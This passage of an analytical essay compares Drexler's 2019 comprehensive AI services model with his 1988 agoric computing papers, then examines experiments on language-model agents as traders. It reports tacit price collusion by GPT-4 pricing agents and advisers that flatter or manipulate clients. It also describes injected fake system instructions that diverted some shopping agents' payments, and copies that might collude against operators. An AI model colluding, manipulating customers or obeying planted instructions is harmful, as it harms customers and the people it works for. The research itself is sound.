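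The two designs also differ in where they put knowledge. In 1988, Miller and Drexler expected it to remain scattered among programmers and their objects, but in 2019 Drexler saw great advantages in collecting it. His example is Tesla, which was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A thousand cars that report to one development center gather experience a thousand times as fast as a single car, and they share the cost of training. If the developers promptly correct each new kind of error, a particular car has at most about a one in a thousand chance of encountering it.

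If this is right, it weakens the case for leaving knowledge where it is, at least for knowledge of how to do a task. Pooled data can teach a car to merge onto a highway in the rain, but not whether today's passenger would rather arrive early or pay less. Much of the 1988 argument concerned knowledge of preferences like these, such as whether a result could wait until tomorrow. Developers of AI services would get this knowledge by asking users and by training models to predict what people approve of. Those models could predict very accurately what people like and still predict poorly how much of something else they would give up for it.

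Property plays a smaller role in CAIS than knowledge does. The closest technical parallel with the 1988 papers is in Drexler's discussion of boundaries between components. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, so a developer who limits what one component receives also limits what it can pass on to others. The 1988 rules for how objects gain access to one another rest on similar reasoning, but they protected each object's property from other objects, while the boundaries in CAIS give developers control over the components. Developers can copy a service, retrain it or restore an earlier version, and the service owns nothing that they would have to respect.

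Drexler proposes well-funded security services that use surveillance and physical defenses to protect against hostile systems. He cites seL4, an operating system kernel with mathematically proven security properties, as evidence that software can withstand hackers. seL4 controls access through capabilities, as the 1988 security design does, but Drexler cites it only for its proofs.

### Customers and profit

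When the report discusses competition for customers, Drexler often worries about it. In one of his examples, an AI adviser can offer a sound plan that would earn $100 for each client who follows it, but only 30% would. A more flattering plan would earn each follower $60, and 90% would follow it. Averaged over all clients, the sound plan earns $30 and the flattering plan $54. A developer who scores advice by its overall results therefore gives the adviser a reason to tell people what they will accept, or to manipulate them into accepting it. Drexler would instead score advice by the results it would have if the client followed it. The sound plan then scores 100 and the flattering one 60, and the adviser gains nothing from manipulation.

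But developers may not want to use this score, because if the flattering adviser is more popular, they can win customers by building it. Drexler compares this with news that spreads whether or not it is true, and with foods that stimulate the appetite whether or not they are healthy. In 1988, he and Miller had expected consumer choice to make computational markets serve human purposes, but in 2019 he pointed out that a system can give customers what they think they want and still harm them.

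The change is even clearer for profit. The basic rule for an agoric object is to take in more money than it spends. Drexler's 2019 examples of dangerous AI systems include one that can read and write to the internet and has the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall.

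These two views are compatible. In 1988, seeking profit was supposed to be useful because encapsulation blocked the most harmful ways of making money. A system that can interfere with power grids has no such restriction. Drexler had good reason to leave out the profit motive where property is not secure.

### The two designs compared

| | Agoric systems (1988) | CAIS (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An object of any size that keeps its own state | A service that a system performs for a client |
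| Ownership | Objects own resources and trade them | Left open, so one company or many could own the services |
| How work is assigned | Buyers choose sellers by price and quality | Embeddings find candidates, and managers or users choose |
| Source of incentives | Income from customers | Training scores and developers' approval |
| Security | Encapsulation and capabilities protect objects' property | Developers limit what components know and use, and security services guard against attack |
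| Human role | People supply the money and decide what to buy | People set objectives, judge results and make strategic decisions |

The entry on ownership reflects Drexler's view that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization. The entry on incentives is consistent with competition in CAIS. Several services may propose solutions to the same problem while others look for flaws, and the developers keep the designs they like. They can judge a design on its novelty and promise as well as its current performance. This may preserve a good idea that no customer would yet pay for. But a design can also survive because its developers like it, whereas an agoric object with no customers would run out of money.

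Drexler gives people a more direct role than the 1988 papers did, but he tries to keep human involvement from slowing research. He separates taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it. Requiring a person to approve every experiment would limit research to that person's speed, but people can set the aims, judge the finished tools and watch for danger while experiments continue. He also expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer excellent options, and there is usually time to choose among them.

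In an agoric system, people with money influence the objects by buying things, and they don't need to understand how the system works. CAIS requires someone to guide and monitor the services. Drexler describes AI tools that could help, including critics and models of human approval. This could give people with little money a say, but it could also leave most people without one if only the services' owners set objectives.

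### Evidence of influence

Drexler was an author of both proposals, which is the obvious reason to suspect a connection. The proposals also take very similar positions on whether an intelligent system must have goals of its own. In "The marketplace of mind," Miller and Drexler had separated intelligence from will, using human society as their example.

In 2019, Drexler used a similar distinction to answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Marvin Minsky had made the point in a conversation around 1990, using the example of a machine that wants only to play the best possible chess and could pursue that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replied that the argument applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A translation system that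 only has to finish a sentence would waste effort by pursuing more resources.

Drexler grants that a whole system of services may still tend to acquire resources, since services that provide value typically gain them. He calls such tendencies *tropisms*, the word for a plant's growth toward light, and says that, like the tendencies of an economy, they do not amount to a will. He describes the global economy as "a prototypical diffuse intelligent system," which is very close to what he and Miller had written about society and markets three decades earlier.

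Drexler also argues that a group of rational agents need not behave as one rational agent. Suppose three services rank three plans from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three services prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, respectively, so majority voting produces no consistent order. Drexler makes the more general point that there is no standard way to combine the aims of several agents into one. He adds that a customer can consult one service and then its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single agent. This reply depends on the services not colluding, which he thinks designers can readily arrange.

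The shared ideas about software are weaker evidence. Drexler lists encapsulation among the practices the services model follows, alongside modularity and the division of programs into clients and servers. But these were common in software engineering. Miller and Drexler had taken encapsulation from there in 1988, and Drexler could have done the same for CAIS without drawing on the agoric papers. The word "service" has an ordinary origin too, since cloud computing companies were already advertising "AI as a service" when Drexler wrote.

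The chapters on automated research, services and agents don't mention Hayek, agoric systems or prices. This is weaker evidence against a strong influence than it would be in most scholarly works, because Drexler writes in the preface that he made "little effort to assign proper scholarly credit" and that familiar ideas very likely have antecedents he didn't cite. An author may also see no need to cite a view he has held for thirty years, but missing citations can't show that the influence was there.

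Some researchers who had discussed CAIS with Drexler and later explained it by analogy with an economy believe that economic thinking helped produce the model. They cite his 1988 work with Miller as a reason, but decline to call it the main source.

Drexler probably carried the idea that a system can be highly intelligent without a will from agoric computing into comprehensive AI services, because he held it in both periods and illustrated it with economies each time. His modular design may also owe something to agoric computing, but ordinary software engineering would explain it just as well. There is hardly any sign that agoric computing's argument about prices influenced comprehensive AI services.

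### Drexler's later revisions

By 2023, large language models had changed Drexler's view of how developers would build services. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized jobs, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialization easier, because developers can start from one broad model and adapt it to a role through further training or instructions.

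In 2019, Drexler argued that a single agent with every ability would be more complex than a set of services, with no benefit to justify the extra difficulty. Language models later showed that one system could have very broad abilities, and he judged that this undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

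In Miller and Drexler's 1988 example, the translator and dictionary were separate objects, possibly by different authors who knew different things. If developers now make both from the same language model, the two contain mostly the same knowledge and perhaps have the same owner. Charging one for the other's help could still show how much computation each job uses, but it would do little to bring together scattered knowledge from suppliers. Customers would still have knowledge about their own needs that the model lacked.

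Drexler later described the matching scheme of chapter 39 as relatively flat and changeable, and thought that a newer model of his, the "open agency," was closer to how developers were using AI. In an open agency, task-focused systems work together through fairly stable patterns of delegation. This resembles a firm more than a market, because each system has a regular role and doesn't have to compete for every job.

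Finally, Drexler became more concerned about selection. In 1988, he and Miller had hoped that competition under market rules would favor honest and useful programs. In 2023, he warned that evolutionary pressure tends to make AI systems more like agents, and that AI can evolve quickly. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-seeking people. As a remedy, he looked to services that interpret what people want and coordinate the work of other models, rather than a return to prices or property.

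## Will advanced AI be many trading services or one large system?

In 1988, Miller and Drexler assumed that knowledge would stay scattered among many programs. A single model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions may have little need to buy knowledge from others. Some work might still be cheaper for it to buy than to do. Companies face the same choice when they decide whether to make a part or order it from a supplier, and economists have a theory of how they choose.

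### Why firms exist

The theory begins with Coase's question of why firms exist if markets coordinate so well. Miller and Drexler added in *Markets and Computation* that if trade were always more efficient, freelancers trading with one another would have driven firms out of business.

Firms survive because they avoid many transaction costs by doing work in-house. When a firm does deal with outsiders, it places larger orders than its employees would place separately, so the fixed cost of each deal matters less.

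Miller and Drexler expected software to follow the same pattern. Some tasks would be too small to bill for, and others would be large enough to trade. For tasks in between, negotiation would be too expensive, but keeping accounts would still help whoever planned the work. Software firms would be the "islands of central direction" within the larger market.

But Miller and Drexler didn't predict how large the centrally run organizations within a market would be. They expected competition to reward whoever found the most efficient size. Their paper quotes 1968 figures for the American economy, which had 80 million workers and 11 million businesses, or about seven workers per business. Coase's reasoning doesn't require an average anywhere near seven. If handing work to outsiders were expensive enough, or if one organization could do everything almost as cheaply as the specialists, a single organization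 could do most of the work in the economy. One giant AI system would therefore be consistent with the 1988 explanation of firms, but the rest of the argument is about trade, and little trade would remain.

### The cost of handing over a task

Suppose a general model can do a task for $1.00 and a specialist can do it for $0.60. Handing the task over costs $0.30, which covers finding the specialist, explaining the task, checking the result and paying. Trade is cheaper when

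specialist's cost + cost of handing over < general model's cost.

Here the specialist costs $0.90 in total, so the general model should hand the task over. If the general model's own cost falls to $0.85, it should keep the task, even though the specialist is still much better at it.

| | General model | Specialist | Handing over | Specialist in total | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.90 | Trade |
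| The general model improves | $0.85 | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.90 | Keep the task |
| Handing over also gets cheaper | $0.85 | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.80 | Trade |
| All the first costs halve | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.15 | $0.45 | Trade |

Progress in AI will probably make general models cheaper, but it can also lower the cost of specialists and of programs finding and checking one another. If all three costs fall at the same rate, the choice between one large system and many trading services stays the same. Somebody who predicts one large system has to argue that general models will improve faster than specialists and the trade between them.

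The size of the order matters too. If the $0.30 pays for an agreement that can cover many tasks, ten tasks cost $6.30 from the specialist and $8.50 from the improved general model. The specialist is then cheaper, although it costs more for a single task. The condition of sufficient scale is therefore likely to hold for some kinds of work and not others.

### Economies of scope

One reason for a single organization to do many things is *economies of scope*, which exist when producing several things together costs less than producing them separately. For example, a gas station that already has a cashier can sell snacks at little extra cost. Economies of scale, by contrast, make each unit cheaper when a producer makes more of the same thing.

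AI training can have both economies of scale and economies of scope. Drexler emphasized scale in 2019, because developers who train a system once can spread the cost over any number of copies. Economies of scope arise when two jobs draw on the same abilities. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a translator and $10 million to train a legal adviser, but both have to learn English, so one model that does both jobs costs only $14 million to train. The combined model saves $6 million in training, but it is larger, so each job costs two cents more to run.

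With 100 million jobs, the combined model costs $2 million more to run but is still $4 million cheaper overall. The two options cost the same at 300 million jobs. At 500 million, the extra running cost reaches $10 million, and the two specialists are cheaper by $4 million. Specialists can therefore be cheaper under heavy use even when a general model costs less to train.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects to Drexler's model on the basis of economies of scope. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If AI services also turn out to need similar faculties, he argues, unifying them would probably be more efficient. It would be more efficient still if the unified system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thinks such a system would be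 the kind of general AI that safety researchers usually worry about, rather than a service.

Drexler's report has an answer to the first part. He expects services to share components, such as one for vision or one for understanding language, and he points out that training a service for one use also trains it for similar uses. The translator and the legal adviser could rent the same language component and save on training without merging, as two restaurants can buy bread from one bakery.

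Economies of scope therefore favor a single system only if sharing a component between separate services is expensive. Many companies now build their products on a language model that they rent from another company, so sharing is evidently cheap enough for some purposes. Ngo's point about learning new tasks is harder to answer. In Drexler's proposal, a development service would build any service that was missing, but a system that can learn a task from a few instructions saves the customer that step.

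### Tasks that are hard to divide

Ngo also doubts that complex tasks divide neatly, and gives his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading. That impression drew on much of his background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

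This claim is partly about the cost of handing over work. To delegate the essay, Ngo would have had to explain everything he understood about the subject, and by then he would nearly have written it. Handing over such a task might cost $3.00 instead of the $0.30 in the example.

Drexler could accept a single service that does both the understanding and the writing, because a service in his model may have very broad knowledge as long as its task is limited. He also thinks critics are wrong to start with one system that can do everything and ask how to divide it, because engineers build broad systems by combining parts that already work. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, would have separate components for seeing, planning and recognizing speech.

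But Ngo's main objection applies to broader services. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, and that weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that understands AI strategy well enough to write essays about it is already a powerful system.

Drexler's best evidence for the division of labor comes from a 2017 translation system. One component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. These "experts" developed their own specialties during training, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. Drexler infers that the incentive to specialize will grow as tasks become broader.

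Ngo could accept all of this, since he has no objection to AI made of modules. He objects to requiring that people specify the modules, or even understand them, because he expects modules that a system learns for itself to work better. The experts in the translation system had specialties that Drexler himself calls peculiar. The example is good evidence that intelligent systems divide labor, but little evidence that they will divide it into services a customer could name and buy.

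Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt in his summary of Drexler's report. He thought the history of machine learning favored *end-to-end training*, in which developers adjust a whole system at once according to its final results, instead of building and training each part separately. Developers had already moved to this approach in computer vision and language processing, and they seemed to be doing so in robotics. Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because systems built from separate parts are usually available sooner and need less computation. But he expected integrated systems to replace them task by task, as developers acquired enough computation and data.

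Drexler had asked in his report what it would mean to train a general system end to end. Such a system would have to hold conversations, drive vehicles and do AI research, and he couldn't see which inputs and objectives would train it well for all these tasks. Systems at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. In emails to Shah, Drexler added that unified agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people imagine them as closed boxes and forget the machinery inside.

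Large language models have since settled much of his question, because they learn many different skills from the single objective of predicting the next piece of text. As the previous section described, Drexler conceded in 2023 that this weakened his argument about complexity. His reply about hidden machinery still has some force, since a general model's abilities make it more expensive to train and run, but it is no longer a reason to think that developers can't build one.

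A reader of Shah's summary suggested a middle course, in which services have separate jobs but train as one system. For example, a keyboard's auto-correction, a translator and several text classifiers could all use the same language service and send their errors back to it, which would improve it for all of them. Shah broadly agreed that there was a spectrum, and said the main problem would be that as the services adapted to one another, people would find it harder to understand what passed between them.

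That would matter for trade as well as for safety. Two services that have trained together are easy to connect, but each is worth less to anyone else. A customer who replaced the translator with a competitor's would lose the benefits of the joint training. Companies often merge with suppliers for this reason.

### Tools and agents

Another objection is that customers will prefer AI systems that act on their own. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen criticizes proposals to limit AI to "tool AIs," which give information while people make the decisions. Google Maps is a tool AI because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

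Branwen argues on economic grounds that people slow automated work down. Suppose software takes 30 seconds to prepare a decision and a person takes another 30 seconds to approve it. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, the total falls only from 60 seconds to 30.3. As long as the person spends 30 seconds on approval, no improvement in the software can make the process more than twice as fast. Eventually people may not even improve the results. In "advanced chess," where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, mistakes by the human partner, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

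He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an intelligent system benefits from choosing what to do next. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial does. Similarly, an AI system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study and how long to think about each one. Branwen reasons that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always match a tool by choosing to only answer questions, and can do better whenever acting helps.

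The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting is useless. That learning takes resources, as does keeping abilities that a task never uses, so an agent that could match the specialist's translation might still charge $0.85 where the specialist charges $0.60.

Drexler's model also allows for much of what Branwen describes. Many of Branwen's examples are choices about computation, such as which part of a sentence to concentrate on or which network design to try. In a world of AI services, development services would make the choices about data and design without needing a general agent with plans of its own. Since CAIS includes agents as products, Drexler has to show only that agents with limited tasks can compete with agents that have unlimited ones, not that tools will beat agents.

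Ngo thinks competition will favor a single system here too. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI system or on the way another carries it out, the company would have no reason to keep that person. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes and carries out decisions, perhaps with the goal of maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others. Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, which seems more plausible for a government with years to plan a railway than for a trading firm.

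It also doesn't take much to turn services into an agent. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why somebody couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call this the unified agent he had argued against, because people could still read the plans before anything happened. But the builder might prefer not to wait for people to read them.

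This matters more for Drexler's hopes for safety than for the 1988 argument. Agoric objects make their own decisions in pursuit of revenue, so they are already closer to Branwen's agents than to his tools. Agents don't have to be large, so even if Branwen is right, the future could still contain millions of small agents that trade with one another, provided that dividing the work among them is cheaper than doing it in one place.

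### Evidence from recent systems

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives some evidence on this question. OpenAI described it as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. Sending easy questions to a cheaper model is a small-scale version of the specialist example. But OpenAI also said it planned to combine these abilities in a single model. Shah had predicted this order, with separate models first and a single one later.

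Anthropic's results give more support to dividing work among agents. In June 2025, an Anthropic engineering post described a research system in which a lead agent splits a question into parts and gives them to subagents that search at the same time. With the larger Claude Opus 4 model leading and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 model searching, the system scored 90.2% higher on the company's internal test than Opus 4 working alone.

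The team was also expensive to run because it used many tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents about fifteen times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so it makes sense only for valuable questions. In a related test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, which a single agent might also do with a larger budget.

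Anthropic added that teams were poorly suited to tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, and that most coding had fewer independent parts than research. This supports both Drexler and Ngo, because research that consists of many separate searches is easy to divide, but work that requires everyone to share the same context is not.

Neither system was a market, though. In Coase's terms, both were islands of central direction, like firms. The router and the lead agent assigned work to models owned by the same company, and neither system had a mechanism for declining tasks or negotiating prices. These systems are evidence that dividing labor can be useful, but not that trade is the best way to divide it.

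### Copies of one model

When one company runs thousands of copies of a single model, the copies have no general skills to sell one another because they have had the same training. They may still have different information, for example if a hospital has given one copy its patient records and an insurer has given another its claims. Knowledge can therefore be dispersed among identical copies, but it comes from the organizations that use them.

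Whether the copies form a market or a firm depends on how they get their work and whose resources they use.

| Arrangement | What decides who does a task | Market or firm |
|---|---|---|
| A company assigns tasks to its own copies | The company's instructions | Firm |
| The company also charges its copies for computing | Internal prices, under rules the company sets | Firm with internal accounts |
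| Different customers rent copies that trade for them | Prices that the customers can refuse | Market among customers, with one supplier of the model |
| Customers use models from competing companies | Prices that the customers can refuse | Market, with competing suppliers |

The hard case is when the hospital and the insurer rent copies of the same model. The two copies may bargain seriously over a bill, because the money belongs to different owners and each owner can reject the deal. To that extent the 1988 argument applies to them, even though they are the same program. But the company that supplies the model can raise its price to both customers on the same day, or retrain the model and change how both copies bargain. A flaw in the model would also affect both sides.

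Copies are also poor at checking one another. Drexler relies on competing services to find mistakes, which he says requires diversity among them. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten independently, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second reviewer is a copy that misses exactly the same errors as the first, one in ten still gets through. Copies with different instructions or information would fall in between. Copies might also cooperate against their operators' wishes.

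Competition among model suppliers would help with the first of these problems. If several companies offer models of similar quality, the hospital can leave a supplier that raises its price, and it can use one company's model to check another's work. If only one company offers such a model, the hospital and the insurer still trade with each other, but both depend on that company.

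## Do markets of AI agents behave as the argument requires?

Suppose the hospital and the insurer do bargain through AI agents. The 1988 argument then holds only if the agents are competent traders, who notice a better offer and refuse a losing one. Prices must also be informative, staying close enough to costs that a program can follow them and put resources where they are worth most. Miller and Drexler had only laboratory auctions as evidence. Researchers have since given language models money, goods and customers, and measured how well they trade.

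### Auctions among very simple traders

Miller and Drexler took their evidence from the economist Vernon Smith, who ran *double auctions* in his laboratory. In these auctions, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a sale takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. *Markets and Computation* describes some experiments in which human traders had little opportunity to use their intelligence. They traded abstract tokens, could communicate only through bids and acceptances, and didn't know what the tokens were worth to anyone else. Prices still moved rapidly to the level that is optimal in economic theory. Spencer Star's simple software traders then did about as well as the humans.

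Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder went further in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), using programs that bid at random and learned nothing. They measured the market's *efficiency*, the total gain from all trades as a percentage of the largest possible gain.

For example, suppose three buyers value a unit at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers can each supply one at a cost of $3, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, at $18 − $8 = $10. If the $4 buyer instead gets the $3 seller's unit and the $10 buyer gets the $5 seller's, the gains are $1 and $5. The $8 buyer can't profitably trade with the $9 seller, so the total gain is $6 and efficiency is 60%.

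In one version of the experiment, the programs could bid any amount. The $4 buyer in the example might then pay $9 for the last seller's unit, which would destroy $5 of value. In the other version, a budget constraint stopped buyers from bidding more than a unit was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost. That constraint alone raised efficiency to nearly 100%, although the traders still bid at random.

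The rules of the auction explain most of this result. The $4 buyer cannot bid more than $4, so the other buyers usually outbid it. The auction also compares the offers, which traders would otherwise have to do themselves. Miller and Drexler were therefore right that simple programs can take part in a market, at least if the market has rules like these.

Efficient trade doesn't guarantee informative prices, though. Suppose the $10 buyer pays the $3 seller $9. The right two parties have traded, and they share the full gain of $7. But a producer with costs of $8.50 might see that price and make more units, even though supply and demand balance only at prices between $5 and $8. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997) that average prices among random traders can differ considerably from the theoretical price, depending on the shapes of supply and demand.

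In 1992, Carl Waldspurger, Bernardo Huberman and colleagues described Spawn, a market that auctioned idle time on networked workstations. It used the same payment rule as Drexler and Miller's proposal for processor time. A task with more funding could buy more time, so funding served as a measure of priority. Spawn showed that such a market could run on real machines, but its main test programs were scientific simulations, whose programmers had no reason to make them cheat one another.

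Later work on software traders was less reassuring about prices. *Robot Markets*, a bibliography that includes the Spawn paper, also lists several 1990s studies of bubbles and crashes, including one on price bubbles in an auction among robots.

### AI agents as customers

In most shopping, unlike in a double auction, customers have to find sellers, question them and compare their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft, simulated such a market. A language model assisted each customer, and another represented each business. The assistants could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay.

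The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A restaurant customer might want two dishes and live music. A purchase had value only if it met the whole request, and the researchers set that value at twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $15 on average, the request was worth $30. A restaurant that offered everything for $12 would leave the customer $18 better off, but one that charged $10 and had no live music would leave them $10 worse off, so an assistant couldn't choose on price alone.

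GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers when they were given the three best matches. Results were worse when assistants had to write their own search queries, though the commercial models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items. This evidence suggests that language models can trade competently when the searching is done for them.

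More choice made the assistants' decisions worse. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. According to the 1988 argument, more sellers should help customers, but these assistants mostly failed to take advantage of them.

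The assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, between 60% and 100% of purchases went to the business that proposed first. This doesn't hurt the customer if all the offers are equally good. But suppose one restaurant proposes a suitable meal for $14 and another proposes the same meal for $11 a second later. If the assistant has already paid the first restaurant, the second gains nothing from its lower price. It would do better to spend money on a faster computer than to cut its prices further. If enough customers used such assistants, competition would no longer push prices toward costs.

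Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the assistants with false awards, invented reviews or text that imitated system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and the false instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Some models can evidently resist these tricks, as Miller and Drexler hoped successful traders would, but customers would need to know which ones.

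Miller and Drexler expected bad assistants to lose customers to better ones. This couldn't happen in Bansal and colleagues' market, because its agents had no history to learn from. The researchers also generated the menu prices at random, so their results show how well agents respond to prices, but not whether agents would set informative ones. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

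### AI agents as shopkeepers

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried an AI agent as a seller by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the store lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.

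Claude often failed to follow the agoric rule of selling for more than its inputs cost, though a program of a few lines can do so. Miller and Drexler had worried that software would be too simple to trade, but Claude's weakness was that it could understand customers' reasons for wanting a discount and be talked into giving one.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 ran the business and largely stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Like Gode and Sunder's budget constraint, these checks helped prevent sales at a loss. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but this agent was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

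Many of the customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, so an ordinary store might have done better. Project Vend also gives little evidence about competitive prices, because it had no rival store. Still, both phases suggest that an agent's competence depends partly on the rules it works under, as in the auctions.

### When collusion pays

Competent traders can also make prices less informative through *collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level by agreement or unspoken understanding. Sellers who are better at making money may be more likely to discover this strategy.

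Suppose *n* equal sellers offer identical translations, and customers always buy the cheapest. If every seller charges the monopoly price, together they make a profit of *M* a day, so each makes *M*/*n*. One seller could cheat by cutting its price by a cent, and earn almost all of *M* for a day. The others would then cut their prices to cost, and no seller would make a profit from then on.

The temptation to cheat depends on how much sellers care about later profits. Economists represent this by the *discount factor* δ, the value today of a dollar of profit that will arrive one period later. A seller that keeps to the high price can look forward to

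*M*/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (*M*/*n*) / (1 − δ).

Cheating is worth *M*. Collusion can therefore last if

(*M*/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

If the total profit is $100 a day, two colluding sellers earn $50 each. At a discount factor of 0.5, that income is worth $50/(1 − 0.5) = $100, the same as cheating, so 0.5 is the threshold for sustaining collusion. Ten sellers earn only $10 each, and their threshold is 0.9. Having more sellers therefore makes collusion harder.

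But frequent price changes make collusion easier. Suppose each seller values a dollar due in a year at 90 cents today. If sellers change their prices once a year, the condition allows at most ten of them to collude. If they change prices daily, the discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9997, and the limit rises to about 3,500 sellers. Software can change prices much more often, so impatience would do very little to prevent collusion in a computational market.

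Collusion also requires sellers to notice cheating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for two sellers when a rival detects a price cut only with probability ρ. With the profits in the example, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + ρ). It is 0.5, as before, if the rival always detects a cut, and rises to 0.8 if the rival detects only one cut in four. The 1988 argument relies on public prices to inform everybody, but they also make it easier to catch a seller that cheats.

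The condition shows when collusion can last, but the sellers must first reach a high price. People often do this by meeting in secret, which is illegal in many countries, but AI agents may not need to meet.

### Pricing experiments with language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself written plans for the next period. The agents could not communicate except through their prices, and neither was told that its rival was a program. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating.

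In this market, the competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, the average price by the end was 1.69. When they instead repeated that profit was the main goal, prices were typically much higher, and in some runs exceeded the monopolist's price. In February 2026, after two years of progress in AI, the researchers repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, and the average price was still above the competitive price, at 1.79.

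Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause of the high prices. The agents' written plans warned against a price war in only about one sentence in 400. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agents set substantially higher prices. Fear of retaliation, which sustains collusion in the derivation above, was therefore part of the cause.

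Impatience had less effect than the derivation suggests. In another test, the researchers told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, and the average price was still 1.69. The agents even wrote about price wars more often. But this instruction was mild. Keppo and colleagues told some agents to care only about the current period, and two such agents charged the competitive price.

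A shopkeeper could use agents like these without intending to collude. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a business into collusion, but that answer is poor evidence of how the same kind of model behaves when it sets prices.

AI agents can collude as buyers too. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, in one set of auctions where the winner paid its own bid. The agents' average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions stressed how low bids increase profit, and 0.6% when the instructions stressed winning. If programs held down their bids for processor time in the same way, the price would understate what the time was worth to them. Drexler and Miller's auctions used a different payment rule, so these results don't show that their design would fail.

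The market in the derivation, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, should be especially competitive. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested this market with ordinary learning programs and language models. Most ordinary learning programs eventually drove prices close to cost, though this could take millions of periods. Some language models kept prices high, and the outcome depended on how the researchers set them up.

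Agents that chose a price every period and saw a full record of their rival's prices could keep prices high. When two competing agents instead received only summaries and, every 25 periods, chose a set of prices with a probability for each, prices moved toward cost. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost. A regulator who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the price.

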